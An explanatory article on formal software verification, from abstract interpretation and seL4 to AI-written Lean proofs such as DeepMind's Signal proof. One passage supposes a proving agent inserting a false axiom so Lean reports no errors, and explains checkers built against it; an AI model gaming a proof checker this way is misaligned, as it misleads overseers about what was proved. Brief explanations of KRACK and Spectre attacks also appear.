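The last upper end is also greater than M, so the analyser raises another alarm, this time a false one. The calculation combined the largest value of low with the largest value of h, which can't occur together in a real run because the difference reaches M only when low is 0. Intervals describe each variable separately, so they can't record this connection.

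Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, describes a way to keep some of these connections. An *octagon* is a set of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, each of which involves at most two variables. (With two variables, they enclose a shape with at most eight sides.) The loop's test gives low − high ≤ 0, so d is not negative, and half of it can't be larger than d itself. The analyser can now reason as follows:

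- d + low ≤ M, because d + low equals high
- h − d ≤ 0
- therefore h + low ≤ M.

The last line guarantees that the sum fits, so the false alarm disappears. Since h is not negative either, the analysis also rules out negative values of mid. Miné's algorithm derives constraints like the third line by treating the constraints as a graph and finding shortest paths. An octagon cannot express h + low ≤ high because it involves three variables, but *polyhedra* can express it because they allow any number of variables in each constraint.

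More precise descriptions take longer to compute. According to Miné, the time is roughly proportional to the number of variables for intervals, proportional to its cube for octagons, and exponential in practice for polyhedra. Even cubic time is too slow for a large program. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* explains that *Astrée*, an analyser for flight-control and similar software, therefore sorts the variables into small groups and relates only those in the same group. For 10,000 variables, the cube is 10^12. If they are split into a thousand groups of ten, the cubes of the group sizes add up to 10^6.

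Abstract interpretation also produces invariants automatically. Take a loop that starts with i = 0 and adds 1 while i is below 1000. Analysing it pass by pass gives the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on for i. Because the upper bound keeps growing, after a few passes the analyser replaces the range with [0, ∞), a step called *widening*. It then uses the loop's test to narrow this to [0, 1000]. The result is an invariant of the kind that Hoare's method requires a person to supply, although it is usually weaker than one a person would write.

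Overflow can also occur in specifications. *Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation* (Logozzo and Martel, 2013) gives the example of a routine that copies part of an array. Its precondition requires start + count ≤ length, to keep the copy inside the array. But if start and count are very large, their sum wraps to a negative number, and an invalid request passes the check. The paper's method rewrites the check as start ≤ length − count, which can't overflow because all three numbers are known to be non-negative. The paper also shows that repairs can depend on how the numbers' possible values are described. For one sum of three 4-bit numbers, intervals allow results up to 9, above the maximum of 7, so no order of addition looks safe. Octagons also record that two of the numbers never add up to more than 3, which lowers the upper bound to 7.

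Verifiers for neural networks use the same idea when they carry intervals, or more precise descriptions, from one layer to the next.

### What automatic verifiers can do now

Most automatic verifiers combine several of these methods. The best evidence of how well they work comes from SV-COMP, an annual competition in which each tool gets a program, a property and 15 minutes of processor time, with no human help. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest round, which evaluated 74 verifiers and had 36,402 tasks in C alone. The scoring discourages guessing, because a tool gains two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

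| Category (C programs) | Tasks | Winner | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) |
| A given error location is never reached | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) |
| Software systems, such as Linux drivers | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) |

The overflow category covers the kind of error in the midpoint line, and its winner made no mistakes. Tools do less well in the second category, where the property can be almost anything, and on code from real systems. Low scores are partly due to the time limit and the lack of human help. A tool that fails on its own may find a proof if an engineer supplies one good invariant.

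The results also show how the methods differ. UAutomizer, which uses counterexample-guided refinement, produced 11,686 correct proofs for C programs in about 200 hours of processor time. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, produced 10,364 in about 24 hours. But Goblint scored no points for finding violations, because over-approximation can raise false alarms, and a tool that reported every alarm as a violation would soon lose its points.

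UAutomizer also made three wrong proofs. The newcomer iekke made 22 in the category for concurrent programs and still came third. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can contain a bug. The organisers can spot a wrong proof because they know the expected answer to each task, but a user with a new program does not. For many tasks they therefore require a *witness*, such as the invariants behind a proof, and run separate programs to check it. UAutomizer lost credit for 736 correct answers because no checker confirmed the witness. The competition does not yet support witnesses for proofs of memory safety, so it accepts those proofs without this check.

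### Proof assistants and refinement

Proof assistants take the idea of a separate checker much further. A small program called the *kernel* decides whether a proof is valid, using only the basic rules of a logic. One such rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". In HOL Light, one of the smallest proof assistants, the kernel has only a few hundred lines of code. All other code, including the commands that search for proofs, has to go through the kernel to prove a theorem.

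In Lean, for instance, a user can state that for all natural numbers low and high with low ≤ high,

low + (high − low) / 2 ≤ high.

The command "omega" then proves it. Omega is a complicated program for solving problems in simple arithmetic, and it may well contain errors. But it has to produce a proof, and the kernel checks every step, so if omega goes wrong, the user sees an error message rather than a false theorem. An error in the kernel would be more serious, and the main defence is to keep the kernel small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

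Proof assistants can express practically anything that mathematicians can, such as a claim about lists of any length, containing any type of item that can be ordered. However, writing the proofs is laborious. Commands like omega handle routine steps, but a person has traditionally had to choose the lemmas, find the invariants and plan the argument, and the finished proof is often many times longer than the program.

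The most ambitious proofs connect several descriptions of one system by *refinement*. A lower description refines a higher one if everything it can do is something that the higher one allows. For binary search there might be four:

- the specification: return a position that holds the item, or "absent" if there is none
- the algorithm: binary search on mathematical integers
- the code: the same search on 32-bit integers
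- the machine instructions that the processor executes.

To prove that a lower-level description implements a higher-level one, one defines a relation R between their states. For the code and the algorithm, R could require the 32-bit values of low, high and mid to equal the mathematical ones. R must hold between the two initial states. Then one shows that whenever R holds and the lower description takes a step, the higher one can take a matching step or stay in its current state, so that R holds again. By induction, every run of the code corresponds to a run of the algorithm. A safety property proved for all runs of the algorithm therefore holds for the code too, once it is translated into the code's terms using R.

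The original midpoint line fails at this point. With low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000, the algorithm sets mid to 1,750,000,000, but the code sets it to −397,483,648, so R no longer holds. Bentley had proved that the algorithm met the specification but not that the code matched the algorithm, and the error was in that second step.

The last step requires a mathematical model of the processor that defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. For example, an addition instruction stores the low 32 bits of the sum of two registers. Engineers can prove that a compiler always produces instructions that refine its input, as they did for the C compiler CompCert, or they can check the compiler's output for a single program, as they did for the operating-system kernel seL4. Hardware engineers also prove that a circuit refines the instruction set. Hoare wrote in 1969 that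 once the program, compiler and hardware had all been proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

Refinement doesn't preserve every kind of property. Suppose a specification allows a program to print any digit. A program that always prints a secret digit refines it, because the specification allows each run, but the program reveals the secret. Non-interference is a property of pairs of runs, so it needs its own proof at the lower level, or a stricter form of refinement.

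The choice of method depends at least as much on the property being verified as on the size of the system. An abstract interpreter can look for overflows in a program far too large to prove fully correct, while a proof of full correctness may take years for a few thousand lines. The choice also depends on what can be learned from a failed attempt. A model checker's counterexample may show a programmer what to fix within minutes, but a stuck proof can mean that the program is wrong, that the invariant is too weak, or just that nobody has found the right argument yet.

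| Method | Human effort | Automation | Typical size of system | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic with a solver | Medium to high: write specifications and invariants | Tool derives and checks the conditions | Single routines, and systems built from them | Proof, or a condition the tool could not prove |
| SAT and SMT solving | Low: state the assumptions and the property | Full, but with unpredictable running time | Circuit blocks and short pieces of code without loops | Proof or counterexample, unless time runs out |
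| Model checking | Low to medium: build a model and keep it small | Full once the model exists | Protocols, controllers, hardware designs and smaller programs | Proof, a run that violates the property, or no violation up to a given length |
| Abstract interpretation | Low to start, more to sort through alarms | Full | Programs of 100,000 lines and more | Proof, or alarms that may be false |
| Proof assistant | Very high, often several person-years | Partial: people guide the proof and the kernel checks it | Usually up to some tens of thousands of lines | Proof checked by a small kernel, or an unfinished attempt |

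## What verified systems have achieved and how they have failed

The best-known proof about a program in everyday use concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. A fault there can undermine everything that runs on top of it. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished proving, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code refines its specification.

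### The seL4 microkernel

Klein (2009) describes a chain of refinement with three levels. An abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, an executable specification fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every call finishes, and no program can subvert the kernel with a buffer overflow or a malformed request.

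According to Trustworthy Systems, which developed the kernel, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The other 1,200 lines start the machine. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and relied on ordinary testing for the instructions that manage the processor's caches.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. Much of the work was finding and proving more than 150 invariants, for instance that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. These figures are from 2009, long before AI began to change how much work it takes to write proofs.

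The proof also exposed defects in the C code. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had uncovered 16 before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were mistakes such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The effort needed to change the kernel later depended on how many invariants the change disturbed. A new call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a permission that expires after a single use affected less than 5% of the code, but the re-proving took about a person-year because the change broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on.

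The team later extended the proof to the binary code on some processors, so that it no longer relies on the compiler being correct, and added proofs of integrity and confidentiality. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years. Its developers have found defects in versions without a proof, such as the one for multicore processors, and small ones in the boot code and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware. This is the project's own count, but the unverified versions are a useful comparison because they come from the same project and still have some defects, though fewer than ordinary software.

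### CompCert and the Csmith tests

The proof of the C compiler CompCert, written in Rocq (then called Coq), shows that the compiler's output always refines its input. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the compiler and its proof at 42,000 lines and three person-years, far less than seL4. They suggest CompCert took less work because a compiler's specification is short and because CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof. But the programs it compiled ran about 12% slower than those from the standard compiler GCC at a common optimisation setting.

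In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers without taking any proofs into account. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each end by printing a number calculated from the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

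This works only if each program has exactly one correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, including signed integer overflow, so compilers may legitimately handle them differently. Csmith therefore tracks what every pointer can point to, adds checks around risky arithmetic and discards any code fragment it can't show to be safe.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in its main open-source rival, LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

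That includes CompCert. One of the programs that it mistranslated returned the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

In C, "1 && x" is always 0 or 1, so it is greater than −1 and the comparison should return 1. CompCert returned 0, apparently because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the source code and contained this bug and five like it. Another problem came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on one instruction's 16-bit offset. The offset can't go below −32,768, but CompCert produced one of −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

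Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified passes. By early 2011, after the developers had fixed CompCert's front end and extended the proof to more of it, six processor-years of testing had found no mistranslation in the latest version, a result no other compiler in the study matched. The result covers only programs Csmith could generate, none of which used floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

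### Flight software and processor arithmetic

Airbus used proof for a narrower property of a much larger program. In November 2003 the abstract interpreter Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, contains no runtime errors. The analysis ran without human help in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus then applied Astrée to the A380's software.

Most of the work went into the analyser rather than the individual proof. Its developers studied the false alarms and extended it to model the calculations that caused them, such as the digital filters that smooth sensor readings. This cut the false alarms on one program of this family from about 1,200 to 11. The result assumes that sensor inputs stay within stated ranges and that the compiler is correct.

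Processor makers came to formal verification after an expensive fault. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. The chip used a lookup table to calculate quotients, and five of the table's entries were missing. Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions, which is why tests had missed it. The company set aside $475 million to replace the chips.

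Within about a year, J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and Tom Lynch had used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the division program of a competing AMD chip rounded every result correctly. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had verified the Core i7's whole execution cluster, the part that computes the results of the processor's basic operations, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of it. The project took about 20 person-years. Such proofs cover the circuit's design and the values it computes, but not manufacturing faults or what an observer could learn from the processor's timing.

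### Verified cryptography

Cryptographic routines suit formal verification well because they are short, their specifications are mostly published mathematics, and attackers have good reason to look for mistakes in them. HACL* is a library of such routines written in F*, a language designed for proofs, and translated into C. Its developers prove that the routines are functionally correct, memory-safe and constant-time. In 2017 the library had about 23,000 lines of F*, which were translated into about 7,000 lines of C. Mozilla began shipping one of the routines in Firefox that year, and Python later adopted HACL*'s hash functions. EverCrypt combines HACL* with verified assembly code and picks the fastest version the processor can run.

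For the routines in C, the trusted base includes the translator from F* and the C compiler. Amazon's s2n-bignum library relies on neither, because its developers write assembly code and use HOL Light to prove theorems about the resulting machine code. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes the library's largest proof so far, for a routine that encrypts and decrypts stored data in amounts from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes.

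The routine processes data five 16-byte blocks at a time. The developers proved it correct for short inputs case by case. For longer inputs, they needed a loop invariant that describes the registers, the memory and the value that makes each block's encryption different. The original main loop had several exits, so they first rewrote it with only one. That made the proof easier, and at a typical input size the new code ran about as fast as the old or slightly faster.

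AWS tests the parts that it cannot prove. The developers ran the specification on examples to check that it matched the published standard, and they compare their model of the processor with real chips by executing random instructions on both. Nobody can change the routine unless the proof still succeeds. By October 2025, AWS had also proved that every assembly routine then chosen for its main cryptographic library was constant-time and memory-safe. It has so far proved these two properties for only part of the newer AES-XTS routine.

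### The HACMS attacks

The most demanding test of verified software against human attackers was HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. A professional "red team" attacked several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Researchers then rebuilt the software and the red team attacked again. According to Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, the attackers had the source code, all the design documents, and six weeks for each round. The rules barred them from touching the vehicle or attacking its hardware.

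The attackers connected to the original quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also gained enough control of the original helicopter's systems to crash it or send it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers.

For the first rebuild, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in Ivory, a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message it received. They did not prove that all 80,000 lines were functionally correct. After six weeks, the red team had not broken in.

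The second rebuild added seL4, which split the computer that handles communications and the camera into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux and unverified camera software. This time the researchers also gave the attackers full control of the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it, and the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

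DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) claims that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked", even in a later public challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers' final report, is more reserved. It reports an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The red team got an aircraft to leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. It also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of its braking was poor. Other weaknesses lay in the radio communications, much of which the programme had excluded from the start, and in engineers' misunderstandings of what their tools guaranteed.

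The two accounts are mostly compatible, since the attackers failed to break in or to escape from the partition but found other ways to cause harm. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from proof, because the original quadcopter had practically no security and the rebuild added authentication that any competent designer would have included. The Linux test is better evidence, because the attackers started with full control of one side of the boundary that the seL4 proof covers.

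### Failures at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in the research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages fail to arrive or, in two of the systems, when a machine crashes. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and documentation, running tests that disrupted the network and the file system, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

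| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated packet could cause the same request to take effect twice |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it requested, after which ordinary requests returned the wrong data.

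None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but as with CompCert, the bugs were in unproved parts next to the proved ones, often in a few hundred lines that nobody had checked as carefully.

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret. The KRACK attack, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, succeeded without contradicting that proof. An attacker within radio range blocks the device's last message. The access point receives no reply, so it resends its previous message, and the device installs the same key again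 and resets its packet counter.

The reset matters because Wi-Fi generates a stream of bits from the key and the counter and combines it with the data by exclusive-or, written ⊕. If two packets p and q use the same stream s, the attacker receives p ⊕ s and q ⊕ s. Combining them cancels s:

(p ⊕ s) ⊕ (q ⊕ s) = p ⊕ q.

An attacker who can guess the contents of p can then calculate q. The key stays secret throughout, so the theorem still holds. But security also requires that a device never use the same key and counter value twice, and the 2005 model did not describe how keys are installed in enough detail to state that property. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model that includes the counters and proved that the corrected protocol resists such attacks.

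*Spectre*, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits speculative execution, which standard models of processors leave out. Consider a program with a perfectly good check:

```
if i < length:
    y = b[64 * a[i]]
```

An attacker first runs this code many times with valid values of i, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed. Then the attacker supplies a value beyond the end of a. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever secret is stored at that position and uses it to choose which element of b to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the element of b stays in its cache, the small fast memory for recent data. The attacker then times a read of each element of b, and the one that arrives quickly reveals the secret.

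In the usual model of a processor, this program never reads outside the array, so a proof that it is memory-safe remains valid even though the program leaks data. Spectre doesn't contradict seL4's confidentiality proof either, because that proof explicitly excludes timing leaks. But a customer who had read only the word "confidentiality" could reasonably have felt misled.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" system

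A reader who is shown a verified system can learn most of what matters from five questions.

1. **Which property?** Ask for the theorem in plain words, and for an example of something bad that it still allows. For the A340 software, that would be a wrong steering command that causes no runtime error.
2. **Of which artefact?** The 2005 Wi-Fi proof was about a design, HACL*'s developers work on source code, and s2n-bignum's proofs cover machine code. The answer can also depend on the version, since seL4 has different proofs for different processors and configurations.
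3. **Under which assumptions?** Ask who has tested them, especially where verified code meets other software. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests mainly this boundary, and it can detect 13 of their 16 bugs.
4. **Checked by what?** A small proof kernel leaves less to trust than a large automatic verifier with scripts around it. Either way, it is worth giving the tool a program with a deliberate error to see whether it objects.
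5. **Kept up to date how?** A proof applies to one version of the code. Ask whether the developers run it again before every release, and what happens to an urgent security fix if the proof fails.

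## Using AI to write proofs about software

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and the effort required has kept full proofs rare. Language models can now write much of such a proof. Their long arguments can look convincing and still be wrong, but these mistakes do less harm in a proof assistant, because its kernel checks every step and rejects the wrong ones.

If a model finds a valid proof of a lemma in only 2% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of producing at least one valid proof, which the kernel identifies. The kernel rejects the failed attempts, so they waste computing time but don't lead it to accept a false statement.

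The kernel checks a proof against the statement in the file. It doesn't know whether this is the statement the user wanted, or whether the file's assumptions are reasonable. Lean accepts this file, for example:

```
axiom shortcut : False
theorem fits (low high : Nat) :
    (low + high) / 2 < 2^31 := shortcut.elim
```

The first line assumes a contradiction, so the rest can "prove" that the midpoint of any two natural numbers is below 2^31, which is false for large numbers. A person is unlikely to write this, but an agent that keeps trying until Lean reports no errors might.

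*AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, treats successful compilation as too weak a test for AI-written proofs. Its strict checker compares each theorem with a separate file of approved statements and allows only three standard axioms. The checker still assumes that the kernel has checked everything already loaded into Lean, so it can't catch code that inserts unchecked theorems. Catching them requires a tool that runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

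Shortcuts taken for speed also add to the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) presents a Lean proof that took about 478,000 processor-hours. Much of the proof uses a command that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without a kernel check. In a toy example, the program had been compiled from an outdated version of its definition, and Lean accepted a proof of "False".

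### The Signal proof

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published the largest demonstration so far, a proof about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use versions of Signal's encryption protocol.

When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone downloads public keys that Bob's phone left on a server. From these and her own keys it calculates several secrets that Bob's phone can calculate too. It adds one more secret from a method designed to resist quantum computers. In outline,

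session key = KDF(s₁, s₂, s₃, q),

where s₁ to s₃ are the ordinary secrets, q is the quantum-resistant one, and KDF is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. This handshake is called PQXDH. Afterwards the phones use a new key for every message:

(next chain key, message key) = KDF(chain key).

Each phone then deletes the old chain key. A thief who steals the current chain key can't run the function backwards, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is called *forward secrecy*. The thief could still calculate later keys, so the phones regularly mix in fresh secrets. Once the thief has lost access to the phone, these secrets prevent them from calculating new keys, which is called *post-compromise security*. Signal's current scheme, the Triple Ratchet, mixes in both ordinary and quantum-resistant secrets.

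Even if a protocol is sound, a programming error that left the old chain key in memory would break forward secrecy. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves its theorems about the compiled program, in the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use. This means that the proofs require trust in a formal model of the processor instead of the compiler.

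AlphaProof Code uses several AI agents with separate jobs. One drafts specifications in Lean under human guidance. Others write the proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. The agents later reviewed the finished proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

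The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, just over 1.2 million lines concern the protocol's security. The other 5.3 million show that the machine instructions do what the protocol requires, which is the refinement step that Bentley's proof of binary search lacked. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that the program has about 140,000 instructions, so this step took an average of about 38 lines of proof per instruction.

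Five people directed the agents for four weeks, or roughly 20 person-weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's advantage, because Signal had already verified parts of its code, which sped up the analysis, and Google has not disclosed the computing cost, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes. Even if the computing was expensive, the proof took little expert time, which had been the main obstacle.

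The security theorems come in two forms. *Symbolic* proofs use Dolev and Yao's idealised attacker, against whom encryption never fails. *Computational* proofs treat messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with limited running time. A typical computational theorem has the form

chance of breaking the protocol ≤ sum of the chances of breaking its parts + a tiny error.

A computational proof of a protocol's security shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its parts, such as the encryption function. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The result about a future quantum attacker is symbolic and covers the secrecy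 of the handshake.

DeepMind made two assumptions about the low-level cryptography instead of proving them. The first is that each routine computes the function it should, which proofs like those for HACL* and s2n-bignum could establish. The second is that the functions are hard to break. Nobody can currently prove this for the public-key methods involved, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science.

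As a test, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the public key check when a connection was set up again. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty program violated one of the security theorems. These proofs are much better evidence than a failure to find a proof would have been, since agents can fail for many reasons. They also show that the specification was strong enough to exclude those two bugs. But the team knew about both bugs in advance, and two is a small sample when automated tools can insert thousands.

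The theorems cover version 0.105.4 of Signal's library, libsignal, linked to a small command-line program for one-to-one chats. They don't cover group chats, key generation, use on several devices, timing leaks, or the phone apps. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out that they also prove nothing new about WhatsApp, which runs its own software. Attackers can already use some of these gaps. Antipov mentions a known way to link a stranger's device to a protected chat without breaking any encryption.

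### From Rust to Lean

Microsoft's project on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, starts from source code instead. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the code that ships rarely looks like the algorithm in a published standard, because programmers rearrange it for speed and for different processors. The proof has to show that the rearranged code still does what the standard specifies.

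Microsoft writes the new code in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. Rust has a rule that helps a great deal here: while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part may use it. Aeneas can therefore turn a routine that alters memory into a mathematical function from the old value to the new one. For example, a routine that adds 1 to a 32-bit number x becomes

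f(x) = x + 1 if x + 1 < 2^32, and an error otherwise.

The proof must then show that the error never occurs and that the result agrees with the standard. Much of the work in proofs about C is reasoning about which parts of memory overlap, and that is not needed here.

Microsoft's approach relies on Aeneas and the Rust compiler being correct, while DeepMind's relies on neither. But Microsoft's approach produces Lean code that still looks like the original Rust, so a person can follow what the theorem is about. Aeneas can't yet translate all Rust code, and engineers sometimes have to restructure code or finish a proof by hand.

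Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code, also uses Aeneas and Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, runs it with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Its first stage covers models of the protocol and the attacker, so it overlaps with what DeepMind has now proved. Verifying the Rust code would still be useful, because Signal's programmers edit that code every day and never edit the machine instructions.

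Lean FRO also gives a rare estimate of time saved on a single task. A proof about the borrow checker, the part of the programming language Move that rejects unsafe uses of references, took 27 working days with AI help. The estimate without AI was five to six months, roughly four to five times as long. Nobody did the proof without AI, so the second figure is a guess, but it comes from people who know how long such proofs normally take.

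### Benchmarks

In the vericoding benchmark, published in September 2025, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program with a proof that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The three sets contained different tasks, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the language alone. But the order makes sense, because Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an SMT solver and needs only hints from the model, while in Lean the model had to write out much more of the proof.

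Those scores are more than a year old, and the field has moved fast since. When Verina, a set of Lean tasks, appeared in 2025, the best general-purpose models proved fewer than 5% of its theorems at the first attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* lists Verina scores of 100% for the company's own system, Aleph, and 96.8% for a rival, Aristotle. These systems can make many attempts, so the improvement isn't all due to better models. On a harder set of 100 tasks from real software, Aleph solved 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

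A high score on such a test shows that a system can prove a theorem someone else has stated. VeriBench (2026) is closer to an engineer's job because it starts from an ordinary Python program and requires the model to write the Lean version, the theorems and the proofs. This is harder to score because the kernel can confirm the proofs, but someone still has to judge whether the theorems are worth proving.

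### Who writes the specification

DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and later founded the verification company Proofcraft, warn of false security when AI writes both the specification and the proof. Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a verified routine that moves money between two accounts. The system writes the routine, specifies that the total of the two balances must stay the same, and proves that the routine meets this specification. The proof is valid, but a customer who "sends" −100 dollars takes 100 dollars from someone else. The proof checker accepts this because the total stays the same and the specification doesn't require money to move in only one direction.

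The usual reply is that people review the specification, which is far shorter than the proof. In the Signal project, the trusted part is 1/250 the size of the rest. At a minute per line, one person could read its 26,000 lines in about 430 hours, which is tedious but feasible, while the 6.5 million lines of proof would take over 50 years of full-time work. Agents chose which 1% of the codebase deserved a second look. This doesn't matter much if they overlooked only proof steps, because the kernel checks those, but it would matter if they overlooked a definition that changes what a theorem means.

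Reviewing a specification works best when there is something independent to compare it with. For the cryptographic library Verified Garbage (2026), language models wrote the assembly code for six types of processor, the proofs, and the first drafts of the specifications. Its developers, who have long maintained widely used cryptographic libraries, then reviewed the specifications by hand. They call the library an experiment. Its algorithms have published definitions, so a reviewer can compare the specifications with those definitions and run known examples. The bank in the example above has no such document, so a reviewer has to notice that a line is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

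People make these mistakes too. While writing specifications for Signal's code, DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the predecessor of the current scheme. Andronick and Klein's warning still seems a good standard for judging AI-written proofs, because a person can approve a specification without doing the thinking about the requirement that writing it would demand.

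Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis objects that testing has found faults in verified code. The studies of CompCert and of verified distributed systems also found such faults. This is a good reason to keep testing, and Microsoft also calls testing and auditing essential. But it is a weaker argument against proof, because neither study found a bug in the proved parts.

The computing power it needs may limit the method more than either objection. Google told Wired that its approach demands a lot of computing, and Chaudhuri sees "a long distance to go" before it can cover the world's software. Cryptographic code also suits the method unusually well, because its routines are short and its requirements are precise.

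### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof about machine code goes out of date quickly. A new version of the compiler can change thousands of instructions even if the source code has not changed, and the old proof then no longer applies to the program in use. Proofs about source code last longer, but they break when the code changes, and sometimes when a new version of the proof assistant handles a command differently.

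Signal's own engineers already maintain and extend some proofs as part of their everyday work. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes these proofs, which cover the core of the code for the quantum-resistant ratchet. The proofs run automatically after every change and raise an error if the change breaks an invariant and might crash the program.

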